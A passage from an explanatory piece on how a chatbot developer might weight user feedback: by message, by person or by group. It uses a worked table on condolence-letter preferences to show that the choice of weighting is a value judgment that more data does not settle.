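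A company can do much of the testing without labeling its users. Panel participants can consent to describe their own backgrounds, and the company can apply what it learns to all its users, for example by fixing a classifier that misreads a dialect. Language and region settings are less sensitive than inferred ethnicity, but less precise.

Another option is to limit how much each user contributes. Giving every user who ever said thank you the same total weight would reduce A's advantage from sevenfold to about twofold if everyone had 50 conversations, because nearly all of A's users and about half of B's would have said it at least once. With only five conversations each, the advantage would still be about sixfold.

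Even with perfect information, the developer would have to decide whose satisfaction counts and how much. Suppose group A has 40% of the users but sends 60% of the messages, and the groups still prefer different kinds of condolence letters. A's preferences would get 60% of the weight if every message counted equally, but 40% if every user did.

| What gets equal weight | Satisfied with effusive letter | Satisfied with restrained letter |
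|---|---|---|
| Each message | 68% | 62% |
| Each person | 62% | 68% |
| Each group | 65% | 65% |

All three rows are correct. Weighting by message favors the people who use the chatbot most, which may be reasonable if they depend on it. Weighting by person counts everyone equally, but small communities will usually lose to larger ones. Weighting by group protects small communities, but gives each of their members more influence than a member of a larger group. The result also depends on how the developer defines the groups, since Spanish speakers could be one group or twenty. More data would make the percentages more precise, but it wouldn't determine which row to use.
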